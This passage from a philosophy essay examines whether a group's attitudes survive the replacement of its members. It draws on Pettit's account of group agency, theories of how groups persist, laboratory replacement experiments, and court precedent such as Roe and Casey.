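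Pettit replies by appealing to joint intentions. People have a joint intention when each intends that they together promote some purpose, intends to do their own part, and forms these intentions because they believe the others have similar ones, and all of this is common knowledge. A joint intention consists only of individual attitudes, so it can make inconsistency a problem for people before they form a group agent. Townsend thinks this may explain the pressure to be consistent but not the response to it. Adopting a procedure that keeps the group consistent looks like something the group itself does, and it could do this only if it were already an agent. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group becomes a person partly because others recognise it as one.

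This objection seems too strong, because one founder can draft a voting rule and the others can go along with it one at a time, each for their own reasons, without the group having acted. The objection also does little to undermine the claim that an existing company's attitudes survive turnover, since the five directors who joined the board over the summer found its procedures already in place.

### How a member takes up the group's intention

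In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) raises a further problem for the proviso. People have to carry out a group's intentions, so Pettit needs to explain how those intentions figure in those people's reasoning. Roth warns that some natural explanations would undermine the claim that the group has a mind of its own.

Suppose that after the vote every manager comes to want the plant closed for its own sake. Their wishes are then enough to explain the closure, much as the bathers' wishes explain the rescue, and they might continue with the closure even if the board rescinded its decision. Suppose instead that the managers obey a domineering chair who makes every decision. Roth points out that we don't need to credit a puppet with a mind when the puppeteer's mind explains what it does, and that the same could be true of a group with a charismatic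 leader. Pettit makes a similar concession about groups with a single spokesperson. We might describe such a group as one individual with unusual powers, rather than as a group agent.

In the earlier calculations, a three-member group's judgment was more likely to survive the random replacement of a member when a chair decided alone than when the group voted by majority. By Pettit's criterion this stability counts for little, because changing the chair's private opinion usually changes the group's behaviour, even though changing the other two members' opinions has no effect. The test has to include the members with the most influence.

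The criterion works best for a manager who lets the board's resolution settle what to do at work but still thinks the plant should stay open. Because the manager's conduct then differs from their private opinion, we have to mention the resolution to explain it. Roth also thinks Pettit needs to explain why it is rational for individuals to take part in such a group. Pay and the lack of a better job are part of the answer for most employees, but they don't explain why an unpaid member of a political party should campaign for a policy they voted against.

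### How much variation is enough?

Pettit doesn't say how many changes in members or their attitudes a pattern must survive. A simple model shows why it would be hard to choose a number. Suppose that closing the plant takes five tasks, each with its own manager, and that each manager has an even chance of privately opposing the closure. Supporters always do their task. Opponents do it with a probability that measures their commitment to the company. In a second version, every manager has a deputy who steps in if the manager does nothing. Deputies are as likely as managers to oppose the closure, and as likely to do the task if they oppose it. If everyone decides independently, the chance that the plant closes is as follows.

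| How often an opponent does the task anyway | No deputies | With deputies |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 24% |
| Half the time | 24% | 72% |
| Nine times in ten | 77% | 99% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

In the first row without deputies, the company resembles the bathers, since it acts only if everyone happens to want the result. In the last row, it meets Pettit's criterion perfectly, because every member is fully committed. Real companies are somewhere in between, and no row is an obvious threshold for agency.

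The deputies also raise the chance of closure from 24% to 72% when the opponents are half-hearted, although nobody's commitment has changed. So a group can get internal robustness from the way it assigns tasks as well as from its members' commitment, but Pettit's proviso covers only commitment.

It is equally unclear which outside circumstances a group's attitude must survive. Pettit asks for "what intuitively counts as a significant variety of situations", and adds that a group's response need be determinate only in situations with which the group is organised to cope. Taken alone, this second condition is too easy to meet, since any system copes with the situations it can cope with. His remark that circumstances must be normal by independent criteria helps to fix this, but it may also let the wasp qualify, since it is experimenters who move the cricket and the wasp's routine may work well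 in its ordinary life.

Jäger found the same difficulty with the size of List and Menzies's innermost sphere. It seems best to treat robustness as a matter of degree and to state the range each time. If we say only that a company's intention to close a plant was robust, evidence can't support or refute the claim, because we haven't said which changes it covers. We could test the more specific claim that the company would have closed the plant with any of the likely successors to its managers.

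### Groups without a spokesperson

In the 2014 paper, Pettit also looks for spokespersons who make commitments on the group's behalf that the group then keeps. The 2023 paper explains such commitments by comparing three ways of telling people about an attitude. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can offer the excuse that they were wrong about their own mind or that they have since changed it. Someone who *avows* the intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who *pledges* it gives up both.

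Pettit argues that a group's authorised statements are always at least avowals. When a company's board announces that the company intends to close a plant, the announcement gives the company that intention, so the company can't later say that the board had misread its mind. The company can also pledge an intention, for example by promising the workers a certain redundancy payment, if being believed is valuable enough to keep it to its word. It can't pledge a belief, because the evidence may change. The "voice" that makes such statements can be a voting procedure instead of a person, provided that members accept its results and it has some way of removing inconsistencies.

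An ant colony has no such voice. Requiring one for agency seems too strict, because the colony would then not be an agent however well it found food and moved nests. A honeybee colony outlives its summer workers, which die within weeks, and adapts to new food sources and dangers, so it appears to have both kinds of robustness. The members' commitment can't explain the pattern's stability, since on Pettit's account insects have no discretion over what they do.

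By 2023 Pettit avoids the strict conclusion, though he uses his terms inconsistently. He defines group agency as something human beings exercise and calls colonies "organic" agents, but later in the paper he refers to the group agents that insects form. He requires members to go along intentionally because of what human beings are like. We regard what we do for a group as something we might have to answer for, so it can't be a reflex, and an organisation that needs our help has to get it through our intentions. He says that, strictly speaking, group agency might not require the capacity for commitment, though any group with an authorised voice will have it.

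On the most plausible reading, robustness makes a group an agent, and human groups achieve it through intentional members and an authorised spokesperson. Other groups may use other means, and it is an open question which of these AI agents would need as members of a group. A spokesperson also lets a group give its word, which a beehive cannot do. Such a group can sign contracts, and others can sue it for breaking them, which is why Pettit, following Thomas Hobbes, calls it a person.

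### Robustness and rigidity

A group whose behaviour survives every change of members may be unable to do anything else. Suppose that in March the company gave its bank, its suppliers and its security firm irrevocable instructions that take effect in December. The plant would shut whoever the directors and managers were and whatever they thought, so the closure would be as internally robust as possible. But the plant would also shut if a buyer made a good offer in October, or if it became the company's only source of profit. Explaining the closure by the company's *current* intention would be the same mistake as crediting the wasp with caution, because the instructions fully explain what happens in December, and none of it depends on what the company then believes or wants.

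Replacing members cannot distinguish this company from one that is still pursuing a goal. To tell them apart, we have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that serves the goal. If the company wanted to close the plant to stop its losses, a good offer for the plant should lead it to consider a sale, and a strike at the removal firm should lead it to hire another firm.

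A group can stay on course without being rigid, however. A company that has pledged a redundancy payment may go on paying when sales collapse because it gave up the right to change its mind. But unlike the company with the irrevocable instructions, it adapts its means. If its bank fails, it will look for another way to pay the workers, while an automatic transfer from that bank would just stop.

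## Is it still the same group after its members are replaced?

A company can keep an intention from March to December only if it is still the same company in December. We assumed this in the plant example, although half the board left over the summer. Philosophers disagree about what makes a group the same group over time. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, contrasts the view that a group persists if it has the same members with the view that it persists if its structure continues. If a group needs the same members to persist, its attitudes can never survive a member substitution, because the group itself doesn't.

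### Groups as their members

The simplest account of the US Supreme Court, that it is the set of its justices, can't accommodate changes in membership, because a set can't gain or lose elements. The Court ruled on *Roe v. Wade* twenty-one years before Stephen Breyer joined it in 1994, so the set that includes Breyer did not decide *Roe*. In *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, López de Sa (2007) discusses a natural repair, on which "the Supreme Court" refers at any time to whoever the justices are at that time, just as "the Chief Justice" refers to whoever holds that office. A complete change of members is then harmless, but only because the phrase comes to refer to a different set of people and no single thing has to survive the change.

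In 2004, Gabriel Uzquiano raised a puzzle for the view that a group is simply its current members. Suppose the Senate appoints all nine Supreme Court justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. On this view, the committee is the Court. But the Court may be in session when the committee is not, and only the Court has the power to interpret the Constitution. Uzquiano concludes that people can make up a group without being identical to it, which also allows the group to have other members later.

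López de Sa replies that the same reasoning would wrongly count one person as two. Suppose the committee elects the Chief Justice as its head. The Chief Justice and the head of the committee chair different meetings under different rules, and their decisions may conflict, but they are the same person. The reply seems right, since one person can have different powers in different offices, and perhaps nine people can too. It answers an objection but doesn't show that the Court is its justices, and López de Sa only suspects that a full defence of that view is possible.

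According to Pagano (2023), most philosophers think a group is a single thing, and they generally argue that a group can change its members but a plurality (some people taken together) cannot. In later work with John Horden, López de Sa takes the minority view that a group is its members.

Wilhelm, in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, also takes this view, and confines each group to a single time. Strictly speaking, Monday's board is not identical to Tuesday's, even if nobody has left. We can still truly say that the board used to have other members, because some of its earlier counterparts, which are groups suitably related to it, have other members. The March board is presumably a counterpart of the December board because the company's charter and a series of appointments connect them. If so, Wilhelm relies on the same facts about organisation that other philosophers use to explain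 how a single group lasts.

### Groups as structures with places to fill

Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, discusses Katherine Ritchie's influential theory that an organised group has a structure of roles that replaceable people fill. A baseball team, for example, has roles for a pitcher and a catcher, and the rules of the game relate these roles to each other. On this theory, the team exists while people fill its roles and stand in the right relations, so every member can be replaced as long as each successor takes up a role.

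Vacancies are harder for this theory than replacements. If the Supreme Court's structure had nine separate places and all had to be full, a single retirement would interrupt the Court's existence. A more flexible structure has one place for associate justices, which any number of people can share, and lets one person fill two places. The Court would then still exist with eight members, one of them an associate justice acting as chief. But if all nine justices resigned on the same day, nobody would occupy any place, and the Court would not exist until the Senate confirmed successors.

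A group can also change its structure, for example when a board adopts a new voting rule. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, holds that groups are the same general sort of thing as material objects, and Strohmaier (2019), in *There Are no Empty Groups*, explains the underlying theory with a car. At any moment the car consists of particular parts in a particular arrangement. A principle determines which parts these are, so the car can get new wheels and remain the same car. Likewise, a reading group of Rory, Paris and Doyle can admit Marty, or accept Paris as its leader, without becoming another group. The theory thus allows for changes in both members and organisation, but which changes a group can survive depends on its principle, which will differ from one group to another. Uzquiano, in *Groups*, later proposed something similar, that a group at a given time is nothing more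 than some individuals who meet a complex condition, such as a certain spatial arrangement in the case of a queue.

Epstein doubts that any one criterion fits all groups. Ritchie's criterion says that two organised groups are the same if they have the same structure, with the same people in the same roles, at all times and in all possible situations. Epstein thinks this is too weak for the Senate, because a body with the same people in the same roles would not be the Senate unless the right act had created it. It is too strong for groups that can't change their members, because a difference in membership is enough to tell two such groups apart. It also puts no limit on how abruptly a group's structure may change.

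Sometimes we can't tell whether a group is still the same one until we know what kind of group it is. In one of Epstein's examples, ten people have a property from April to June, nobody has it over the summer, and eleven people have it in the autumn. If groups of this kind must exist continuously, these are two groups; otherwise they may be one. Looking at the kind of group seems most promising for companies and courts, because the law specifies how they begin and end. A company does not ordinarily end when its directors leave, so the company that closed the plant in December was the one whose board had voted in March.

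### Replacement over time and supposed replacement

The causal argument doesn't depend on whether the group is still the same after its members are replaced. List and Menzies state their conditions in terms of relevantly similar possible situations, which need not be later in time. To apply the conditions to the closure, we ask what would have happened in December if the company had had other directors then. This supposes a replacement at a single time, unlike the actual replacement over the summer, when five directors left and five others joined.

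A group's attitude can survive the actual replacement of its members when it would not survive a hypothetical replacement, and vice versa. A family firm may keep the same four directors for thirty years, even if four other people would have carried out its plans in the same way throughout. A club may replace all its members in a decade, with each member choosing a like-minded successor. Its policy survives these replacements, though it might have lapsed if almost anyone else had joined. Actual turnover, including turnover in experiments, is therefore imperfect evidence about hypothetical replacement, because other things, such as prices and contracts, may change in the meantime.

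Supposing that a group had different members also raises a question of identity. López de Sa notes that the points about times also apply to possibilities, since President Clinton could have appointed someone other than Breyer to the Supreme Court. If a board has its members essentially, that board could not have had other directors. But List and Menzies's conditions concern whether a property is present, not which object has it. The relevant property could be that whichever board runs the company has a resolution to close the plant and has not rescinded it. Different boards could have this property even if none of them could have had other members. We could also follow Wilhelm and ask what this board's counterparts would have done.

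Even if the board in December was a new group, the March vote could still have helped cause the closure, because one group's decision can lead another to act. But we could no longer say that a single company had the same intention throughout, and this matters for blame. If today's Exxon were not the group that once disparaged climate science, it would be much harder to hold it responsible for doing so.

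### Charters, laws and outside events

According to *Supervenience and the social* (2015), Epstein objects to supervenience on the grounds that social facts can differ without any difference in the facts about individuals.

The modest version of the objection concerns only the members. Suppose a legislature removes a court's authority over building disputes while the judges are asleep. Nothing about the judges changes, but the court can no longer make binding rulings on those disputes. In the stronger version, the difference need not involve anyone's attitudes. If a club's charter dissolves it when its clubhouse falls down, a landslide can end the club before anybody hears of it. According to Strohmaier, Epstein's book *The Ant Trap* (2015) argues that some facts about the Supreme Court do not depend even partly on facts about its members. For example, the Court has the power to reverse lower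 courts whoever the justices are.

This creates a problem for arguments from member substitution. If a company's intention survives the replacement of every director, that may be because a contract or statute keeps it in place, and may have little to do with the members or how they make decisions.

One reply is that things like board minutes and budgets are also part of the attitude's realizer. The company's intention to close the plant consisted partly of a board minute and a line in the budget, so part of its realizer remained when directors left. On this view, Epstein's examples show that the realizer includes more than people, not that the group's attitude is separate from its realizer.

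One drawback of the reply is that replacing the members now changes only part of the realizer, so an attitude that survives the replacement may still be fragile in other ways. It might not survive the loss of the written minute or a court order invalidating the March vote.

It also makes downward exclusion too easy to establish, because the more detail the realizer includes, the more harmless ways there are to change it. If the realizer includes the page number of the minute, the company would still have closed the plant had that number been different, so the exact realizer is not a difference-making cause. Since nobody thought the page number mattered, a fairer comparison is between the intention and the parts of the realizer that might matter, such as who the managers are and whether they accept the board's decisions.

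Some laws can be left out of the realizer. Epstein uses "anchors" for the facts that set up a kind of group and give groups of that kind their properties. A constitutional rule that five votes out of nine decide a case looks like an anchor for the court, whereas the written judgment in a particular case looks like part of what realizes the court's judgment in that case. We can hold the anchors fixed when we vary the judges' votes, as we held majority rule fixed for the court that divided five to four.

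Individualists still dispute the larger point. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) answers the challenge that some social properties depend on physical factors that are not facts about individuals. An individualist could answer that a document affects what people do only because somebody reads it, remembers it or expects others to obey it. This is plausible for most of a document's effects, but it doesn't make the document redundant. If the managers remember the resolution as "close the plant in December" and the minute reads "in January", they may change their plans when they check it. In any case, *Rescuing ontological individualism* observes that practically nobody still uses claims about what society is made of to defend methodological individualism.

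### A precedent that outlives its judges

William Rehnquist, the last remaining justice from the Court that decided *Roe v. Wade*, died in 2005, but the decision stood until the Court overruled it in 2022. A hypothetical case makes it easier to change one factor at a time.

Suppose a state's highest court rules in 1990, by five votes to four, that builders are liable for hidden defects for ten years. By 2015 all nine judges have left. In 2020 a wall collapses eight years after a builder finished it, and a trial judge follows the precedent and orders the builder to pay. Six of the highest court's nine current judges privately think a five-year limit would be fairer, but they also think a court should not overrule a precedent merely because it would have decided the case differently.

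The votes of 1990 are over, so they cannot realize the court's judgment in 2020. By then, its realizer includes the published ruling, the current judges' respect for precedent and the trial judges' practice of following the highest court.

| Situation in 2020 | Does the highest court hold the ten-year rule? | Does the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | Yes |
| Nine other judges, who also respect precedent | Yes | Yes |
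| The court adopted a five-year limit in 2019 | No | No |
| The court adopted a five-year limit in 2019, but a new statute restored the ten-year limit | No | Yes |
| All nine seats are vacant | Disputed | Yes |

If the nearby possibilities are like the first three rows, the court's judgment is a difference-making cause of the payment, and the exact realizer is not. All these situations are in 2020, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether the court of 2020 is the same group as the court of 1990. Nine judges with no respect for precedent might have overruled the ten-year rule, but a court that changes its mind can still affect what builders pay.

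The reply that documents belong to the realizer can't hold for every document, as the row with the statute shows. If the legislature would have imposed a ten-year limit anyway, the court's judgment made no difference to the payment. The published ruling and the statute both keep the limit in place, but only the ruling loses its force if the court overrules it. This suggests that the documents that help realize a group's attitude are those that would lose their effect if the group changed its mind by its own procedures.

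Epstein and Strohmaier disagree about whether a court still exists when it has no judges. In an illustration that Strohmaier quotes, Epstein assumes that the Supreme Court, once it exists, continues "in perpetuity", so it would survive the resignation of all its members. Strohmaier compares the empty court to a vacant presidency. If a president dies, the office and its power to pardon remain, but there is no president until someone else takes over. Similarly, on this view, an empty court is an office that a group could fill, but no group exists in the meantime. Strohmaier interprets the statement that a company with no physical parts owns patents as a claim about what the company would own if it had such parts. We could understand talk of the empty court's judgments in the same way.

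Trial judges would presumably keep applying the ten-year rule while the seats were vacant, so the builder's payment doesn't by itself show that any group currently holds the rule. In the original 2020 case, the court has nine judges, and the six who prefer a five-year limit could vote to adopt it. They keep the ten-year rule because they respect precedent, so the rule is the present court's judgment as well as a consequence of the 1990 vote.

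## What happens when the members of human groups are replaced one by one?

The imaginary court of 2020 kept its ten-year rule because its new judges respected precedent. Since the 1950s, psychologists and sociologists have used small laboratory groups to study whether people who join real groups do anything similar. In the replacement method, a group works on a task, and at intervals a newcomer replaces one member. Each replacement counts as one generation. Some experimenters plant a norm in the first generation and see how long it lasts. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, consider the replacement method a useful model of firms with high staff turnover, and of small societies that keep their traditions through births, deaths and migration.

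### A planted illusion

A stationary point of light in an otherwise dark room seems to move. According to *Autokinetic Effect*, people who estimate alone how far it moves each settle into their own range, but the estimates of people who call them out in a group gradually converge. Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in the 1930s to study how norms form. He also had confederates posing as participants give greatly exaggerated estimates, and most of the real participants then gave similar ones.

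In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell ran a version of Sherif's experiment in which group members were replaced one by one. The first groups consisted mostly of confederates who exaggerated their estimates. After each round, one member left and a new participant joined. Once the confederates were gone, the early participants began to leave too. Mesoudi and Whiten report that clear traces of the exaggeration remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Estimates then returned to the level of control groups without confederates.

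The norm therefore outlasted the confederates, who had only pretended to hold it. In a group with four seats, everyone who had heard a confederate would be gone three generations after the last confederate left. Any exaggeration after that must have come from people who had learned it second-hand.

Jacobs and Campbell were more impressed by the decline. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports that they concluded social influence alone could not maintain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". They inferred that any belief that does last, even a superstition, must have some value of its own. This inference seems too quick, because every newcomer to the dark room could see the light, and what they saw pulled their estimates back towards the usual range. Few people who join a church or a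 court have comparable private evidence about the right answer.

### What makes a norm last?

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) planted strategies, instead of estimates, for solving a task. As Caldwell and Eve describe the result, groups passed on an effective strategy for several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. This fits Jacobs and Campbell's view that people keep what is useful to them. But the survival of the effective strategy is weak evidence of tradition, because newcomers might have discovered it themselves. The loss of the complicated strategy is more informative, because it means that a group can drop a planted practice within a few replacements if its members see an easier way to do the job.

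Lynne Zucker's 1977 experiment used the moving light again, but with instructions emphasizing that participants belonged to an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten report that newcomers then adopted the arbitrary norm significantly more faithfully. In a later review, Zucker (1987) identified two elements that theories of institutions share. An institutional pattern has a rule-like quality that seems external to the people who follow it, and it is part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular individuals. She also criticised earlier definitions for making persistence part of the meaning of "institutional", because explaining persistence by institutions would then be circular. Her experiment avoids this circularity because the instructions came first and the persistence was a result.

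Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that Zucker's result may reflect an evolved tendency to conform within one's own group. A simpler explanation is that newcomers who think they have joined an organisation take the existing estimates as the way things are done there. Pettit's criterion relies on a similar commitment, which Zucker strengthened with only a few sentences of instructions.

Caldwell and Eve studied a different influence, which was how easily newcomers can tell what works. They had 100 people build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, in 20 chains of five. Each builder earned £1 plus 50 pence for every 10 cm of height. The builders worked separately and saw only photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The first builder in each chain saw two towers that the experimenter had made. Both had square bases in half the chains and tripod bases in the other half. From the third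 builder onwards, nobody saw the experimenter's towers.

In half the chains, the builders knew their pay depended directly on the height they reached. In the rest, they believed the tower would first undergo five minutes of structural tests and might collapse. There were no tests, and the experimenter sat beside the tower without touching it.

Caldwell and Eve scored the towers on four features, leaving out two chains in which the deception seemed not to have worked. The table shows the average number of features that towers by the last three builders in each chain shared with the original design.

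| Original design | Builders expected a test | Builders expected no test |
|---|---|---|
| Square base | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Tripod base | 1.9 | 1.4 |

When builders expected a test, their towers resembled their own chain's original design more than chance would predict, but when they expected no test, the towers were no closer to that design than to the other one. The square design was worse, with towers averaging 39 cm compared with 54 cm in the tripod chains, but builders copied both designs about equally well. So an inferior practice can survive after everyone who saw where it came from has left, at least while newcomers are unsure whether an alternative would work better. Even in the chains that expected a test, the resemblance was fading, and Caldwell and Eve expected it to disappear within a few more generations.

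### Red and blue anagrams

Unlike these experiments, one that Baum, Richerson and colleagues reported in 2004, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, required participants to reach decisions as a group. The researchers recruited 278 students at the University of California, Davis, and put them in groups of four. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations.

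Before each trial, the four members had to agree on whether to solve an anagram from a red card or a blue one. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid each member 25 cents, but the group then had to wait through a time-out of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute on average, so we can estimate what each member would earn in one generation if the group chose only one color.

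| Time-out | Only red | Only blue | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weak preference for blue, with frequent changes |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | General preference for red, but two groups later shifted sharply towards blue |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

Members began instructing newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. Most of the instruction was accurate, but some was false, such as the claim that time-outs lasted five minutes. About 10% of the rules newcomers heard were false when time-outs lasted two or three minutes, compared with 4% when they lasted one minute. Baum and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have helped get newcomers to comply. Members seldom just told a newcomer what to choose. Sometimes the group instead picked the unpopular color once to show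 the newcomer what happened.

The preference for red is weak evidence of tradition, because red also paid better when the time-outs were long. A group could have returned to red after every replacement because each new set of members worked this out. Mesoudi and Whiten make a similar point about several replacement experiments, including this one, which had no control condition in which individuals worked alone for the same time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, have since compared groups and chains with people who learn alone.

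Two pilot groups provide better evidence. With a two-minute time-out, both got into the habit of choosing only blue anagrams, which cost them money. The experimenter eventually made them solve some red ones. Most participants did not notice that no time-out followed, and both groups went straight back to blue. The payoffs favored red, so they cannot explain the return to blue. The experimenter had changed what the groups did on a few trials without changing the policy they were following.

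In experiments in the early 1980s, Chester Insko and colleagues had groups fold paper models and trade them with other groups, replacing one member of each group with a newcomer about every 20 minutes. Some groups developed and passed on a rule that the longest-serving member was in charge. When the leader leaves, a group can keep following such a rule only by changing who is in charge.

### Passing it on

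All these results have a rival explanation in terms of individuals alone. A newcomer learns from the people already there, forms an opinion, and later influences the next newcomer. Sherif's participants kept to the group's standard when he later tested them alone, so each seems to have carried a copy of the norm. If so, the norm could survive by passing from person to person, as a rumor does, without the group itself holding it.

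Experiments without groups support this explanation. In *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions*, for example, the builders never met. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), new norms emerged as people passed information along chains of four generations, starting from texts about an imaginary island where, for instance, purple berries are poisonous to one kind of creature. In the simulated society of *Initial prejudices create cross-generational intergroup mistrust* (2018), mistrust between two groups continued even after unprejudiced individuals had replaced all the prejudiced ones. Early prejudice and some conformity to peers' opinions were enough to make the mistrust last.

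How people pass on a practice also affects its stability. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher (2003) in which successive pairs played a game that paid only if both players chose the same option, though each option paid a different player more. Long periods of agreement developed when players received advice from their predecessors, but choices kept fluctuating when players saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs.

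A simple model shows how far transmission between individuals could explain the fading of the light illusion. Suppose a three-person group starts with two confederates and one real participant, and one member is replaced each generation. The confederates leave first, followed each time by the longest-serving member. Each newcomer hears the other two members' estimates, adopts a fixed share of their average exaggeration, and keeps that estimate. The table shows how much of the confederates' exaggeration remains in the group's average once both have left.

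| Share that newcomers adopt | First generation without confederates | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 15% | 6% |
| 80% | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| 95% | 92% | 86% | 81% |

If newcomers adopt half of what they hear, the norm has almost disappeared by the fifth generation, which is roughly what Jacobs and Campbell found. If belonging to an organisation makes newcomers defer more to the others, the norm lasts longer, as in Zucker's experiment. The model leaves out newcomers' influence on older members, although *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019) notes that such influence is usually possible in replacement experiments. Including this influence would probably make the norm fade faster, because newcomers bring in ordinary estimates.

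So a norm can survive replacement for a while without the group doing anything as a group. The norm could still have effects, though. In the model, a newcomer responds to the average of the other two members' estimates, and would give the same estimate if one of them had said a little more and the other that much less. Under List and Menzies's conditions, the average, but not the exact pair of estimates, could then be a difference-making cause of the newcomer's estimate. The norm may have its effect through transmission between members.

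A bigger problem for applying these experiments to companies and courts is that an average of estimates is what List calls an aggregate attitude. The participants in the dark room never had to turn their estimates into a single judgment. Baum and colleagues' groups did have to decide together, but all four members had to agree. Unlike the company in the plant example, none of these groups could hold a judgment that most of its members rejected.

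### Changing the norm but not the members

Replacing members tests only persistence. A causal claim also requires dependence, which an experimenter could test by changing the norm while keeping the same members.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Did the same members act under different norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Campbell | Exaggerating confederates or none | No |
| Weick and Gilfillan | An effective strategy or a more complicated one | No |
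| Zucker | Whether the group seemed to be part of an organisation | No |
| Baum and colleagues | The length of the time-out | Only if a group changed its own strategy |
| Caldwell and Eve | Square or tripod towers, and whether builders expected a test | No |

Comparisons between groups can partly make up for this if the participants come from the same pool. Jacobs and Campbell's control groups gave ordinary estimates, and some of Caldwell and Eve's chains kept features of whichever design they started with, so later behavior did depend on what the experimenters had planted. But the experimenters had planted some people's estimates and photographs, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of a group's norm from the effect of what its members said or built.

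One of Sherif's experiments kept the most influential member the same. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, he used seven pairs, each with a real participant and the same confederate. The confederate's estimates centered on a different value in each pair. In the first, they ranged from 1 to 3 inches and centered on 2. Here too, the norm varied only because the confederate's estimates did.

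Baum and colleagues' groups sometimes revised their policy. When time-outs lasted two or three minutes, a group's choices tended to change in the same generation as a burst of talk about strategy, or in the next one. This suggests that the conclusions members reached in discussion affected their choices. But each generation included a new member, and a persuasive newcomer could have started both the discussion and the change.

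### A court with new members

Field evidence is harder to interpret. Baum and colleagues point out that cultural change is often too slow to study within a single research grant, that people may behave differently when researchers are watching, and that researchers usually can't control the important variables. Another problem with courts and boards is that somebody selects the newcomers, often for their opinions.

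The US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* by seven votes to two in 1973. By 1992, six of the seven justices in the majority had left the Court, while both dissenters remained. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Court kept *Roe*'s central holding by five votes to four, although it gave states more room to regulate abortion. Three of the five wrote that their view of liberty, combined with the force of precedent, outweighed any reservations they had about keeping that holding. Like the judges in the imaginary court, they treated an inherited ruling as a reason in itself.

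The Court overruled both decisions in 2022, again by five votes to four. Three of the five justices who voted to overrule had joined since 2017, and President Trump, who appointed them, had promised to choose opponents of abortion. The ruling had earlier survived the replacement of six justices. We therefore learn little from the number of new members unless we also know how the appointing presidents chose them and whether the new justices felt bound by the Court's earlier decisions.

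The events of 2022 also provide some evidence about dependence. In May, *Politico* published a draft opinion and reported that five justices had voted to overrule *Roe* after hearing the case in December. The same nine justices stayed on the Court until the ruling. A Missouri law banned most abortions if the Court overruled *Roe*, but the ban took effect only on June 24, when the Court issued its decision. Missouri's ban depended on the Court's official judgment, and the reported views of five justices were not enough to trigger it. An individualist can reply that individual justices also issue the judgment.

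## Can individuals alone explain why the attitude persists?

Someone who accepts that Missouri's ban depended on the Supreme Court's official judgment may still think that individuals explain why such judgments last. Each new justice has reasons for keeping or overruling a precedent. If we knew all of those reasons and the votes they led to, mentioning the Court might not tell us anything more about why *Roe* stood for 49 years.

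### Robust regularities

In *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, List and Spiekermann try to reconcile methodological individualists with holists, who think that things like states, institutions and cultures are significant too. Such things might be significant because they exist in addition to individuals or because they have effects of their own, and a person can believe either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes the view that social scientists need holist explanations from the bolder view that some of these explanations need no microfoundations (accounts of how individuals bring about the result). Van Bouwel recounts how social scientists argued about microfoundations in the 1980s.

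List and Spiekermann hold that a social regularity requires a non-reductive explanation when it is robust to changes in its individual-level realization. "Builders pay when the court finds them liable" is robust in this way if it holds whichever judges form the majority. If a regularity lacks this robustness, an explanation in terms of individuals may be enough. Their examples come from the study of ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. The table applies the criterion to one imaginary regularity from each field.

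| Field | Supposed regularity | What varies among individuals | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic conflict | Riots rarely spread in towns where two communities run the market together | Who the traders are and what they privately think of the other community | The joint running of the market |
| Social networks | News passes between two villages that have at least one friendship between them | Which two people are friends, and why | The link between the villages |
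| International relations | Weaker states form alliances when one state becomes much stronger than the rest | Who the ministers are and what motivates them | The distribution of power among the states |

Any of these could turn out differently. If a town stayed peaceful only because one respected trader went from house to house denying rumors, and riots began after that trader died, we should explain the peace by what the trader did.

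The criterion concerns the attitude's link to action, not why the attitude persists. Joint control of the market may prevent riots whoever the traders are, but it may last only because each new trader finds it profitable. An individualist can therefore accept List and Spiekermann's point about effects and still claim that facts about individuals explain why the attitude persists.

### Voting to get one's way

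Lars Moen argues that we misunderstand a group's judgments if we ignore what its members are trying to achieve. His main example in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) is a committee of three that must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure. Everyone agrees that the candidate should get tenure if and only if they are both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks the candidate is only a good researcher, and C thinks the candidate is only a good teacher. If the committee uses the premise-based procedure and everyone votes sincerely, the candidate gets tenure, although B and C think this is a mistake.

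B and C can foresee this result. If they care most about the tenure decision, both will vote that the candidate is a poor researcher and a poor teacher. The group will then reject both premises by two votes to one and deny tenure, as it would in a direct vote on tenure.

Suppose that B cares most that the committee recognises the candidate's research, and C cares most that it recognises the teaching. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote sincerely and the candidate gets tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Moen expects them to vote for tenure against their own opinion, because awarding it commits the committee to the premises they care about, so the candidate gets tenure again. Moen concludes that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine the outcome.

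This conclusion holds only when B and C care about the same kind of thing. If one cares about the tenure decision and the other about a premise, whether the attitude persists depends on the procedure.

| What B and C care about most | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Both care about a premise | Tenure | Tenure |
| Both care about the tenure decision | No tenure | No tenure |
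| One cares about a premise, the other about the tenure decision | No tenure | Tenure |

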